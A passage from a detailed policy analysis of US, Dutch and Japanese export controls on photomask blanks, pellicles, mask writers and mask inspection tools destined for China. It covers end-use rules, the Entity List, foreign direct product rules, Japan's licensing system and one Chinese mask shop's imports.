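The Dutch government followed in 2025, announcing a licence requirement for certain measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April (Government of the Netherlands, *Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened*, 2025). The legal text, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), repeats the American limits for wafer defects and alignment measurements but omits the paragraph on wafer shape and has no entry for mask inspection. According to van Gerven's *Metrology equipment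 to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (2025), the wafer controls affect ASML, which sells both optical and electron-beam inspection tools.

The same Dutch text does restrict one DUV mask item, computational lithography software for DUV mask patterns. Dutch officials were thus willing to control DUV masks through software, but they did not restrict the inspection hardware.

In November 2025 the Dutch government shortened its national list because the EU had taken over many of the items. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) kept the entries for wafer inspection and DUV software, and again added nothing on mask inspection. Summaries of the EU's 2026 update, such as AEB's, mention no new equipment for DUV masks. Spain's national list includes chip inspection equipment, according to Global Sanctions, though Spain has no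 leading supplier of mask inspection tools.

Controls on wafer inspection tools can still make mask defects harder to find. A fab that suspects a mask is defective can print a test wafer and look for flaws that recur at the same point in every field. A sensitive wafer inspection tool makes this check more reliable, so a fab that cannot buy one depends more on inspecting the mask itself.

### How much the DUV gap matters

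China has many machines that could use good DUV masks. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, relays an estimate that China's stock includes 270 ASML machines able to make 7-nanometre processors. Immersion machines, the best DUV kind, focus light through water. To make 7-nanometre processors, they need sets of closely matched masks, which mask shops cannot produce reliably without inspection and placement metrology.

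Company accounts show that China is a large market for inspection equipment in general. KLA earned 43 per cent of its revenue there in the year to June 2024 and 33 per cent in the following year. Early in 2025 it estimated that the December 2024 rules would cost it about $500 million in sales that year. But KLA sells far more equipment for wafers than for masks, and those rules also restricted sales to particular companies. Neither KLA nor Lasertec publishes its Chinese sales of DUV mask tools separately. As with laser mask writers, licensing records would not help to estimate them.

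The missing control probably matters less for inspection than it appears from the list, because 3B002.c may already cover the best tools that handle both kinds of mask. Chinese mask shops can also keep using the equipment they bought during years of open sales. A new control would mainly limit sales of upgrades and spare parts, and sales to new mask shops, and the end-use rules already cover some of those sales.

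Placement metrology is the more important omission. Multiple patterning depends on it directly, and because it can partly make up for the limits of an older mask writer, it weakens the control on writers. The most precise tools come mainly from Carl Zeiss and KLA, whose line comes from a German business it bought in 2008. A control on these tools would therefore need German cooperation, but not the wide agreement among Japanese and South Korean suppliers that a control on DUV blanks would require.

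## United States rules based on buyer, use and foreign manufacture

Mask goods that can go to China without a licence under the control list may still need one because of who is buying them or how they will be used. Other rules restrict the help Americans may give and extend US law to some equipment made abroad.

Most of these rules apply only to goods that are subject to American export law. These include all goods made in the United States or shipped from it, and normally any foreign product if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. A blank made in Japan from Japanese materials therefore falls outside American export law unless a foreign direct product rule covers it.

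### Supplies for advanced fabs and toolmakers

The main end-use rule is section 744.23 of the export regulations, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. A supplier needs a licence for any item subject to American law if it knows the item is for making chips at a Chinese facility that produces advanced-node chips. This includes goods not named on the control list, such as uncoated quartz plates. Knowledge includes having reason to know, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking questions.

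If the supplier cannot tell whether a fab makes advanced chips, the rule covers only listed electronics equipment, materials, software and know-how. DUV blanks are on the list but DUV pellicles probably aren't, so the supplier would need a licence to send the fab blanks but probably not pellicles.

Section 744.23 also requires a licence for any listed item that is for developing or producing chipmaking equipment in China, including mask writers and inspection tools. An American company would need a licence to sell a listed component to a Chinese company developing a mask writer. The rule also applies if a German company first builds the component into a larger part for the same Chinese customer.

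The bureau made an exception to this part for making the masks in 3B001.g, 3B001.h and 3B991.b.2.a and the DUV blanks in 3B991.b.2.b. It did so because the control list classes masks as equipment, and this part could otherwise have covered supplies for every mask shop in China. The exception does not include the EUV masks in 3B001.q, or EUV blanks and pellicles. So an American supplier can sell a DUV inspection tool to a shop that makes ordinary masks, but needs a licence if it knows the shop will use the tool to develop EUV masks.

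It is less clear how the advanced-fab part applies to an independent mask shop. The paragraph's heading refers to items "at" a production facility, which suggests that the goods must end up in the fab. A blank goes to the fab once it has been made into a mask, so a supplier who knows which fab ordered the mask probably needs a licence for the blank. An inspection tool stays in the mask shop, so the rule probably does not cover it, even if it checks masks for advanced chips.

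Officials presume denial when the buyer has its headquarters in China, and approval when an American or allied company controls the buyer. They review applications case by case when a foreign product that needs no American licence does the same job. An American maker of DUV blanks could argue for case-by-case review because Japanese companies sell equivalent blanks.

A temporary general licence gives some relief to foreign toolmakers with suppliers in China by letting American companies send less sensitive items to Chinese workshops that make parts for American or allied companies. In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security set the licence to expire on 31 December 2026.

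### Limits on what Americans may do

Section 744.6 applies to people and companies instead of goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024) explains that it can restrict an American's assistance even when no item involved is subject to American law. The section grew out of controls on weapons of mass destruction, and in October 2022 the bureau extended it to chip production in China.

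A "US person" is an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under American law (including its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States. A US person needs a licence to ship foreign-made goods to an advanced-node fab owned by a Chinese company, to arrange the shipment, or to service the goods there.

Under the August 2026 eCFR text, a US person needs a licence to help send China any foreign-made EUV pellicle, machine for making EUV pellicles or coating EUV blanks, or EUV mask inspection tool, whoever the buyer is. The rule does not list 3B001.f.3, the paragraph for mask writers, so an American broker could help a Japanese company sell a mask writer to an older Chinese fab without an American licence, though the Japanese company would still need a Japanese one.

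In April 2024 the bureau added 3B001.j, the entry for EUV blanks, to the list because it had left the entry out by mistake, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*. The December 2024 version omitted the entry again, and it was still missing in August 2026. This may be another drafting error.

The rule exempts individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or an allied country, provided no Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. An American engineer employed by NuFlare can therefore service a mask writer in an advanced Chinese fab, but would need a licence to do that work for a Chinese toolmaker. The exemption covers only individuals, so American companies still need licences.

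### The Entity List

A supplier often cannot reliably learn what a Chinese fab makes. Companies asked the government to name the advanced fabs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security responded in December 2024 by adding more of them to the Entity List.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials can list an organisation if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it acts against American security or foreign policy interests, or is at significant risk of doing so. Each entry specifies which goods need a licence, and most cover everything subject to American law. Under those entries, an American supplier needs a licence to send the organisation even a plain chromium blank, whatever chip it will be used to print.

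The December 2024 rule also created an exception for listed fabs that were not making advanced chips. It covers AT-only goods, which could include DUV blanks and mask inspection tools. The supplier must notify the bureau 45 days before shipment, report the installation of equipment within 30 days, and confirm each year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced chips. Only one fab qualified when the exception began.

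Some Entity List entries are marked Footnote 5, which covers companies involved in producing advanced-node chips. The advanced-fab part of section 744.23 does not apply to these companies because the bureau considered the Entity List requirement sufficient.

### Two rules for foreign-made equipment

By late 2024 the bureau had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying chip equipment made outside the United States with American technology. It therefore created two foreign direct product rules. One covers sales that involve Footnote 5 entities. The other, the semiconductor manufacturing equipment rule, covers a shorter list of equipment for any buyer in China.

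A foreign-made item on either list becomes subject to American law if it has one of these connections to American technology:

- It is the direct product of specified American technology or software.
- The factory that made it, or an essential machine in that factory, is itself a product of such technology.
- It contains something, such as a chip, that came from a factory or machine of that kind.

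The third connection covers almost any modern mask writer or inspection tool. The bureau presumes that every chip fab uses at least one qualifying American tool, so an exporter must treat a single ordinary chip in the machine as a warning sign. Blanks, masks and pellicles contain no chips, so they need one of the other connections. A Japanese EUV blank would probably qualify if its maker coated it with a Veeco machine. One that its maker had to test on an American tool might also qualify, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) counts testing equipment as essential.

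The table shows which mask items each rule covered in December 2024, before exemptions for partner countries.

| Item | Entry | Footnote 5 rule | Equipment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise mask writers | 3B001.f.3 | Yes | No |
| Less precise mask writers | 3B991.b.1.j and b.2.d | Yes | No |
| DUV mask inspection tools | 3B991.b.2.e | Yes | No |
| Mask repair tools | 3B991.b.2.d.3 and 3B992.b.6 | Yes | No |
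| EUV blanks | 3B001.j | Yes | No |
| EUV masks for chips outside 3A001 | 3B001.q | Yes | No |
| Masks for chips in 3A001 | 3B001.g | No | No |
| DUV phase-shift masks | 3B001.h | No | No |
| Most other DUV masks | 3B991.b.2.a | No | No |
| DUV blanks | 3B991.b.2.b | No | No |
| EUV pellicles and equipment for making them | 3B001.l and m | No | Yes |
| Machines that coat EUV blanks | 3B001.k | No | Yes |
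| EUV mask inspection tools | 3B002.c | No | Yes |
| DUV pellicles and uncoated quartz plates | None by name | No | No |

The legal text of the December 2024 rule excludes finished masks (3B001.g and h) from both the definition of covered goods in section 734.9 and the licence requirement in section 744.11. The bureau's table of 17 December 2024 agrees on the goods covered. In the rule's explanatory part, one passage lists these masks among the exclusions from the Footnote 5 rule, but another passage's list of exclusions omits them.

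The lists may have changed since. By August 2026 the matching list in section 744.6 had gained another lithography paragraph, 3B001.f.6.

The Footnote 5 rule covers much more DUV equipment than the other American controls do. It can apply to a foreign-made laser writer or DUV inspection tool even if a supplier could ship the same tool from the United States to an unlisted Chinese company without a licence. It does not cover DUV masks or blanks.

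The Footnote 5 rule is also written more narrowly than the older rules for companies marked with Footnotes 1 and 4. It applies if a Footnote 5 company is a party to the sale, or if the goods will become part of equipment that such a company makes or buys. The older rules also cover goods "used in" producing what the marked companies buy. When an independent mask shop buys a foreign mask writer, the machine produces masks but does not become part of them. The sale therefore seems to fall outside the Footnote 5 rule, even if a Footnote 5 fab buys every mask the shop makes.

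### The end of the minimum content test

The bureau also changed the 25 per cent content test for the same equipment, so that no minimum share of American content applies if a foreign-made machine contains a listed American chip. A $40 million mask writer could become subject to American law because it contains a $10 chip.

This applies to any sale to China of goods on the equipment rule's list. For most other chip equipment, it applies only if the buyer is a Footnote 5 company. The wording of the Footnote 5 provision does not exclude DUV masks and blanks, but they contain no chips, and section 744.11 requires no licence for them anyway.

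### Relief for partner countries

Some exports subject to American law do not need an American licence. The December 2024 rule largely exempts exporters from 33 partner countries, including Japan, Germany, Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it exempted them because their governments belong to the international control regimes and can restrict key equipment themselves. Japan's exemption from both rules was still in place in October 2026, according to TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that publishes guidance on the subject.

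The Footnote 5 exemption applies whether or not the partner country controls the item. A Japanese DUV inspection tool is exempt even though Japan's control list does not cover such tools. Under the rule, exports from partner countries still need an American licence only when a company with a Chinese parent ships goods in 3B993, which are mainly for processing and inspecting wafers.

Under the equipment rule, the exporter must be in a partner country and must not have a Chinese parent company. An exporter in another country can also qualify if its government lists the same item and applies the same licensing policy.

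South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are not among the 33 countries. The equipment rule could apply to an EUV pellicle from the South Korean maker FST if the pellicle has the necessary connection to American technology. South Korea still avoids most of the Footnote 5 rule because it belongs to a wider group of allies. For these allies, the rule covers only 3B993 goods, and only if the ally has no equivalent control. Exporters based in Taiwan and Singapore face the full Footnote 5 list.

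It is unclear whether a partner company's factory in another country is exempt. Hoya's plant in Singapore has a Japanese parent, which suggests it is exempt under the Footnote 5 rule, but the rule also covers companies headquartered in Singapore, and a local subsidiary might meet both descriptions. The equipment rule is clearer because its exemption depends on where the exporter is located.

Resale inside China can also require an American licence. A Chinese dealer that sells a used Japanese mask writer to a Footnote 5 fab needs a licence, but a Chinese subsidiary of the Japanese manufacturer would not need one for the same sale. Moving a machine from a warehouse to the fab that originally ordered it does not count as a transfer.

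### Four sales

Under these rules, the seller of a Japanese DUV blank needs no American licence to supply a Footnote 5 fab. The Footnote 5 rule excludes the blank, and Japan is exempt anyway. Section 744.23 does not apply because the blank is not subject to American law. An American competitor would need a licence to sell the same fab an identical blank.

The Footnote 1 rule, which applies to Huawei and its affiliates, may still cover DUV blanks that the Footnote 5 rule excludes. It covers any foreign-made item with the specified connection to American technology and has no exemption for Japan. If the blank maker used an essential American machine and knew that the fab would use the mask to print chips for Huawei, it might need an American licence.

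A multi-beam mask writer from Austria for the same fab is on the Footnote 5 list and contains chips, so it is subject to American law. Because Austria is a partner country, the manufacturer needs no American licence, though it still needs an Austrian one.

The exemption leaves a larger gap for less precise machines. Mycronic's SLX 3 does not need a list-based licence from Sweden either, while an American company would need a licence to sell the fab a comparable laser writer because of the Entity List.

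Suppose a Chinese mask shop that is not on the Entity List orders an American inspection tool that is for DUV masks only. The shop makes ordinary masks for several fabs. The seller probably needs no licence, even if some of the masks are for advanced chips, because the tool is controlled only for anti-terrorism (AT) reasons, the exception for mask making applies, and the Entity List restrictions don't cover the shop.

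The seller would need a licence if it knew the shop planned to use the tool to make EUV masks, and probably also if the shop is inside an advanced fab. The bureau can also inform a company that a particular sale needs a licence, which lets officials stop the sale without rewriting the rule.

An American blank maker probably needs a licence to supply an American-owned mask shop in China if it knows that the blank will become a mask for an advanced fab there. The shop's American ownership may not secure the presumption of approval, since the fab is Chinese. The shop could avoid the licensing problem by buying Japanese blanks.

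A DUV mask made in China from a Japanese blank is often not subject to American law, although an older foreign direct product rule may cover a phase-shift mask made with controlled American know-how. But section 744.6 applies to American companies even when the goods are not subject to that law. A mask-making subsidiary incorporated in China is not a US person, but its American parent is. The parent would probably need a licence to arrange or authorise deliveries to a Chinese-owned advanced fab, while a Japanese-owned mask shop in China could deliver the same masks without one.

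### How companies get around the rules

These rules depend heavily on who the buyer is and what the seller knows, so companies can try to hide both. The Bureau of Industry and Security described several such tactics in December 2024, when it added eight "red flags", warning signs that a seller must resolve before going ahead. The list shows what worried officials, but not how often each tactic occurs.

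Several warnings concern a new company that takes over a listed company's work. The new company's senior managers or process engineers may have come from the listed company, or it may order a machine with specifications that a seller originally developed for the listed company. Another warning concerns a distributor with no factory that orders equipment the manufacturer would normally customise and install for the final user. A mask inspection tool ordered through such a distributor could end up in a listed fab.

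Other warnings concern buildings and equipment. The rules treat each building as a separate facility, so a company could order supplies for a building that makes older chips and use them in the advanced fab next door. If the buildings are physically connected and chips can pass between them during production, the seller must now treat both as advanced unless it can show otherwise. Sellers must also investigate requests to service a machine that someone has altered for more advanced work, or that may have reached China without a required licence.

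Manufacturers can also stay just outside a technical definition. The old test for advanced DRAM used an 18-nanometre half-pitch, and fabs could fit in more memory without crossing that limit by redesigning the cell or stacking chips. In December 2024 the bureau replaced the half-pitch test with tests of cell area and memory density, and has since tightened both.

The red flags depend on suppliers asking the right questions and refusing profitable orders when the answers are poor.

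### The suspended rule on affiliates

The Entity List normally applies only to the companies it names. A listed fab could therefore move its mask shop into an unlisted subsidiary and order equipment through it. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* describes the affiliates rule of September 2025 as an attempt to close this loophole.

Under that rule, restrictions apply automatically to any company that is at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed entities (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Their stakes count together. If one listed fab owned 30 per cent of a mask shop and another owned 25 per cent, the rule would cover the shop because their combined stake would be 55 per cent. The shop would face the strictest conditions that applied to any of its listed owners, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective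 November 10*.

JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains that the rule would also require a licence when a seller knew a buyer had a listed owner but could not determine that owner's share. That would make a simple shell company less useful for hiding ownership, but the rule would still not cover a mask shop owned by a local government or by its own managers.

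The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade agreement with China. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months.

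In December 2026, a supplier could still treat an unlisted subsidiary as separate from its listed parent, provided the supplier did not know that the goods were for the parent. The ownership rule will return after 10 January unless the bureau acts again. This matters for mask equipment because it often ships a year or more after it is ordered, and the rules in force at shipment apply.

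## Japan's licensing system

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) decides which photomask blanks, pellicles and mask-making tools need an export licence and who gets one. Japanese companies lead in blanks and are among the main suppliers of mask writers, pellicles and EUV mask inspection tools. The United States exempts Japan from most of its rules on foreign-made chip equipment, so usually only the Japanese government can stop a Japanese mask writer or blank from going to China.

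### The law and the list

Japan's export controls are based on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Article 48 covers goods and Article 25 covers technology (Hogan Lovells, *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*). The Act names no products. A Cabinet order sets out broad categories, such as equipment for making chips, and a METI order gives the technical specifications (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*). METI can therefore add a new mask tool by amending its own order, provided the Cabinet order already has a suitable category.

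Japan's entry for mask writers sets the same limits on spot size, placement and overlay as the American entry. *リソグラフィ装置（貨物等省令第６条第十七号ヘ、ヲ、エ、テ）* (2026), a guide by CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises exporters, reproduces the text as of April 2026.

Apart from those limits, the Japanese entry is worded more broadly than the American one, which requires "specially designed" equipment with a deflected, focused beam. The Japanese entry covers any electron-beam, ion-beam or laser equipment designed so that it can make masks. It therefore probably covers an electron-beam machine that JEOL designs mainly for wafers but also equips to write masks, if the machine meets the limits. The maker of a laser writer with an array of tiny mirrors could not avoid the Japanese control by arguing that its machine uses a different type of beam. The Japanese wording matters more than the American wording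 for machines shipped from Japan.

### Individual and bulk licences

An exporter normally needs a separate licence for each sale. According to Hogan Lovells, the paperwork includes the contract, the end user's details, the shipping route and drawings of the plant layout. METI may also ask for a certificate in which the buyer states how it will use the goods.

Companies with good internal controls can apply for a bulk licence instead, which covers many shipments. Three types matter for chip equipment:

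- A general bulk licence covers less sensitive goods going to trusted countries.
- A special general bulk licence reaches more countries, but the company must have a compliance programme and accept an inspection by METI.
- A specific bulk licence covers repeated sales to one established customer.

For the chip equipment that Japan listed in 2023, exporters to China can use only the specific bulk licence or individual licences. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that sales to China would need individual licences, but the rules also allow a supplier to make many shipments to a long-standing Chinese fab customer under one specific bulk licence if METI agrees.

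METI controls know-how more strictly than goods. A Japanese company can send EUV pellicles to an American fab under a general bulk licence, but it needs a specific bulk licence or an individual licence to show an American partner how to make them.

Exporting without a required licence can lead to up to ten years in prison and an export ban of up to three years. A company can be fined up to ¥1 billion or five times the value of the goods, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine for a machine worth ¥5 billion would be ¥25 billion.

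### The 23 items of July 2023

On 31 March 2023 METI proposed controls on 23 kinds of chip equipment, and they took effect on 23 July. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) lists three for cleaning, eleven for deposition, one for annealing (heat treatment), four for lithography, three for etching and one for inspection.

Four of the 23 items concern masks, according to METI's order, *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2023). The table lists these four and three items added in 2025 alongside their American counterparts. METI labels its paragraphs with Japanese characters, which are written here in Roman letters.

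| Item | METI order | In force | US entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for making EUV pellicles | Art. 6, item 17 *ru* | July 2023 | 3B001.m |
| Machines that deposit EUV mask reflectors | Art. 6, item 17 *mu* | July 2023 | 3B001.k |
| Inspection tools for EUV blanks and patterned masks | Art. 6, item 17 *fu* | July 2023 | 3B002.c |
| EUV pellicles | Art. 6, item 17-2 | July 2023 | 3B001.l |
| EUV masks | Art. 6, item 17-3 *ni* | May 2025 | 3B001.q |
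| Design software for multiple patterning | Art. 19(3), item 10 | May 2025 | 3D993.b |
| Computational lithography for DUV masks | Art. 19(3), item 11 | May 2025 | 3D993.c |

In the Japanese text, one item added in 2023 is equipment designed to inspect either mask blanks or patterned masks. The English list by Nakagawa and colleagues describes this item as "mask blanks" or equipment for testing patterned masks, which could give the impression that Japan also added EUV blanks that year. EUV blanks were already on the Wassenaar list.

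In CISTEC's *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), a set of comments on the draft, exporters asked whether the pellicle entry excluded machines that also make pellicles for 193-nanometre lithography. The final text requires the pellicle, but not the machine, to be specially designed for EUV, so a machine that can make both kinds probably needs a licence.

The same comments suggested limiting the new control on DUV lithography machines to those that align layers accurately. METI did not do so in 2023, but in September 2024 it narrowed the control to machines with an overlay error of 2.4 nanometres or less.

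### All destinations, with 42 on easier terms

The 2023 controls apply to every country. According to CISTEC, Yasutoshi Nishimura, then trade minister, said Japan was not targeting a particular country or following the American rules of October 2022. Jiji Press described the controls as aimed at exports to China and in line with US policy. Nakagawa and colleagues say the United States had asked Japan and the Netherlands to introduce similar restrictions.

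Both accounts have some support. CISTEC noted that one deposition paragraph of Japan's list covered at least 95 per cent of what the American entry 3B090 then controlled, while ten other paragraphs, including the one on EUV mask reflectors, covered equipment that 3B090 did not. But the licensing terms clearly treat China differently from Japan's partners.

Exporters can use the easier bulk licences for 42 destinations. According to CISTEC, these are the 42 Wassenaar members minus Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Nishimura said exports to about 160 other countries, including China, would need individual licences.

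### Later additions

The September 2024 amendment changed seven of the 2023 paragraphs but none of the four on masks. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) explains that the ministry reviewed the thresholds so that companies could compete with foreign rivals on equal terms. The amendment also added controls on electron microscopes for copying chip designs and on software that turns the microscopes' images into a layout.

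A larger revision followed on 28 May 2025. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) lists EUV masks among the additions. As in the American entry, the mask must use a listed blank and may have a pellicle attached. The two software entries in the table were introduced at the same time. They apply to the multiple patterning that Chinese fabs use, so Japan, like the Netherlands, was willing to restrict DUV mask work through software.

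Japan's 2025 revision added controls on sensitive tools for finding defects on patterned wafers. CISTEC (2026) prints the US entry 3B993.q.1 beside this control for reference, and the limits are the same. Another new paragraph covers tools that measure the alignment of layers on a wafer. Neither covers equipment for inspecting DUV masks or measuring pattern placement on them.

Japan also began to control equipment for upgrading DUV immersion machines, including anything designed to raise their average hourly output by 1 per cent or more. The lithography entries have no such rule for mask writers, so an unlisted writer does not become controlled if an upgrade only makes it faster. The same is true in the United States.

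In 2025 Japan also added powerful AI chips to the item that lists other controlled chips, whereas the United States has a separate entry for them, 3A090. If Japan's older control on masks for listed chips applies to that whole item, it now covers binary DUV masks for AI processors, which the American mask entries leave out.

The next list change took effect on 14 February 2026. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) describes new controls on equipment for making peptides, certain metal powders and modules with programmable chips, but none on masks. After all these changes, Japan still had no list entry for DUV blanks, DUV pellicles or DUV mask inspection tools.

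### The catch-all control

Japan has catch-all controls on unlisted goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons. Until October 2025, the conventional-weapons control required a licence for most destinations, including China, only if METI told the exporter to apply.

CISTEC Journal (2025) describes three problems with this control. Japan did not require exporters to apply for a licence when they knew of a military use, although its allies already did. A company that consulted METI about a doubtful sale risked being ordered to apply, while a competitor that did not consult it could go ahead. Buyers in countries of concern could also obtain goods through friendly countries, which were exempt from the control.

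Since 9 October 2025, exporters have had to apply for a licence if they themselves consider it likely that certain sensitive goods, such as machine tools, integrated circuits and drone parts, will help to develop conventional weapons (METI, *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて*, 2025). If METI suspects diversion, it can now also order an exporter to apply for a licence to ship to a friendly country.

The new duty covers only goods whose tariff codes METI has listed. For other goods, according to METI (2025), exporters must check for conventional-weapons use only when shipping to destinations under United Nations arms embargoes. China is not one of them. If METI has not listed the code for a DUV blank, the new duty does not apply to its sale to China, but the control on weapons of mass destruction still does.

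The test for suspicious buyers covers only information that appears in the contract, in documents the exporter has obtained or in messages from the importer. If the sales office had such a document before shipment, the export was illegal even if the compliance staff found it only afterwards. In its published answers to exporters, METI (2025) says that a Japanese supplier's knowledge from a newspaper that a Chinese customer develops weapons does not meet the test by itself.

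American law is much stricter about what a supplier should know, and it also covers different end uses. A supplier in the United States may need a licence for a DUV blank because the fab makes 7-nanometre phone processors. The Japanese catch-all applies to weapons-related uses, so a Japanese supplier with the same knowledge would have no reason to apply. This difference in end uses matters more for DUV masks than the recent revision does.

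### Companies, engineers and foreign factories

Japan also publishes a Foreign User List of organisations that raise concerns about weapons development. METI's *大量破壊兵器等の懸念又は通常兵器の開発等、取引状況等の確認を要する外国・地域所在団体の情報を提供する「外国ユーザーリスト」を改正しました* (2025) counts 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions, 87 more than before. METI stresses that it is not an embargo list. An exporter can supply a listed organisation without a catch-all licence if the goods clearly will not go into weapons. By contrast, most entries on the American Entity List require a licence whatever the goods are for.

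Japanese law is also less restrictive after the first sale. Hogan Lovells notes that it does not generally restrict re-exports, though METI can ask an exporter to agree to report them. An EUV pellicle exported to Singapore under a bulk licence could later move to China under Singapore's rules alone. A Chinese company that resells a Japanese mask writer inside China may need an American licence, but usually not a Japanese one.

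Goods that Japanese companies make abroad fall mainly under the law of the country where they are made, because Japan has no counterpart to the US foreign direct product rule. When Hoya ships an EUV blank from its Singapore factory, Singapore's authorities decide on the licence. METI can still control the know-how that Hoya sends to the factory from Japan.

Japan's rules on its citizens' work abroad are also looser than those of the United States. According to Hogan Lovells, the Act does not restrict Japanese citizens who live abroad and work in another country's chip industry. A Japanese engineer living in Shanghai could therefore help a Chinese company develop a mask writer without the licence an American would need, as long as nobody transfers controlled technology from Japan.

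Whether servicing needs a licence probably depends on the work. METI's order covers parts and accessories for listed machines, so a NuFlare engineer probably needs a licence to bring a new beam-switching chip to a mask writer in China. Programs designed to operate the writer also need a licence. But the order does not list ordinary repair know-how, so a visit to clean or adjust the machine may not need one. Nakagawa and colleagues describe the control more broadly, as covering technology related to use. A cautious company would ask METI first, which Hogan Lovells says is common practice.

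### How METI uses its powers

The rules leave METI wide discretion over sales to China. Nishimura said in 2023 that the new controls were not an embargo and that METI might approve a sale if it found no risk of military use. Companies had told the ministry they expected only a limited effect.

That forecast was made before the controls began, so it does not show what happened to later applications. METI's papers on the list changes of 2023 to 2026 give no approval or refusal figures for mask equipment or any other item. The published rules also do not show whether Chinese mask shops are receiving Japanese mask writers under licence or waiting indefinitely for permission.

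### Why Japan is cautious

Japan has no entry for DUV blanks partly because of how it writes its control list. The United States can limit a licence requirement to exports to China and a few other countries. Japan's chip controls cover all destinations, so listing DUV blanks would also affect supplies to ordinary fabs elsewhere. Bulk licences would ease sales to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, but Israel, where Intel has a large fab, is not a Wassenaar member and would fall outside the 42 destinations eligible for them.

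Controls on DUV blanks and pellicles would also put Japanese companies' existing sales at risk, because Chinese fabs need these goods regularly. By contrast, Chinese fabs have little immediate use for most of the equipment covered by Japan's EUV controls. DIGITIMES notes that Japan does not make EUV lithography machines, so these controls apply to supporting equipment such as tools for depositing mask layers.

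China has shown that it can retaliate against Japanese companies. In June 2026 it added 20 Japanese organisations to its export blacklist, including the National Institute for Defense Studies and a defence subsidiary of Mitsubishi Electric, according to CNA's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export blacklist* (2026).

ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that in September China began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to form thin films containing silicon, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent while an anti-dumping investigation continues. A Chinese buyer of $1 million worth could have to pay an extra $992,000. The measure covers Shin-Etsu Chemical, which also makes DUV blanks and pellicles.

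These measures are weak evidence that China punishes Japan for export controls in particular. Beijing says it imposed the deposits because of unfair pricing, and relations had already been poor since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene in a conflict over Taiwan. But the deposits show how easily China can single out a material that a Japanese mask supplier sells. METI has to weigh that risk against American pressure, which would grow if Congress passed the MATCH Act, which sets a deadline for allies to align their controls.

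## What masks and mask tools China can buy and make

At least one Chinese mask shop has kept receiving advanced foreign tools since the controls tightened. In early 2023, Guanshi Technology, a Nanjing company that mainly makes display components, began ordering equipment for a mask shop in Ningbo. Its first electron-beam mask writer arrived in July 2024, and a writer for 28-nanometre masks followed in December 2025.

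Guanshi Technology (2026) gave these dates in a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange about its plan to raise up to 700 million yuan by issuing shares. The company therefore had a reason to present its progress favourably. But the exchange asked for detail, and Guanshi's sales figures are much less impressive than its summary of them.

### One mask shop's imported tools

By the end of 2025 Guanshi had received 31 imported machines worth 1.2 billion yuan, or about $170 million.

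| Equipment | Machines |
|---|---|
| Mask writers | 3 |
| Baking, developing, etching and resist removal | 5 |
| Measurement of position and line width | 6 |
| Defect inspection | 6 |
| Simulation of the printed image | 2 |
| Repair | 2 |
| Cleaning, pellicle mounting and other support | 7 |

All the key equipment is foreign, and the main machines came from the United States, Japan and Europe. According to Guanshi, suppliers first examine a buyer's shareholders, staff, finances and technical ability. They then send the buyer's details to their own governments for review, and quote a price only if the buyer passes. Delivery takes 18 to 48 months.

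Guanshi doesn't name the manufacturers or say which licences they obtained. But a writer for 28-nanometre masks is probably an electron-beam machine covered by 3B001.f.3, since Mycronic's most precise SLX laser writer only makes masks down to about the 90-nanometre node. If so, the exporter needed a licence, most likely from Japan or Austria, and got one. One delivery doesn't show how many other applications officials refused, but it suggests they aren't refusing every Chinese mask shop.

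Guanshi still needs more foreign equipment. It plans to spend 192 million yuan of the new money on writers, inspection tools and software for 28-nanometre masks, and 302 million on writers and inspection tools for masks at 40 nanometres and above. A machine ordered in mid-2026 would arrive between late 2027 and mid-2030, based on the delivery times the company describes.

### Why customs figures reveal little

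Customs statistics don't show which types of mask-making machine China imports. The international tariff code 8486.40 covers machines for making and repairing masks, but also machines for assembling chips and handling wafers. China's own subdivision, 8486.40.10, separates out the mask machines, but it puts multi-beam writers in the same category as old laser writers and mask etching machines.

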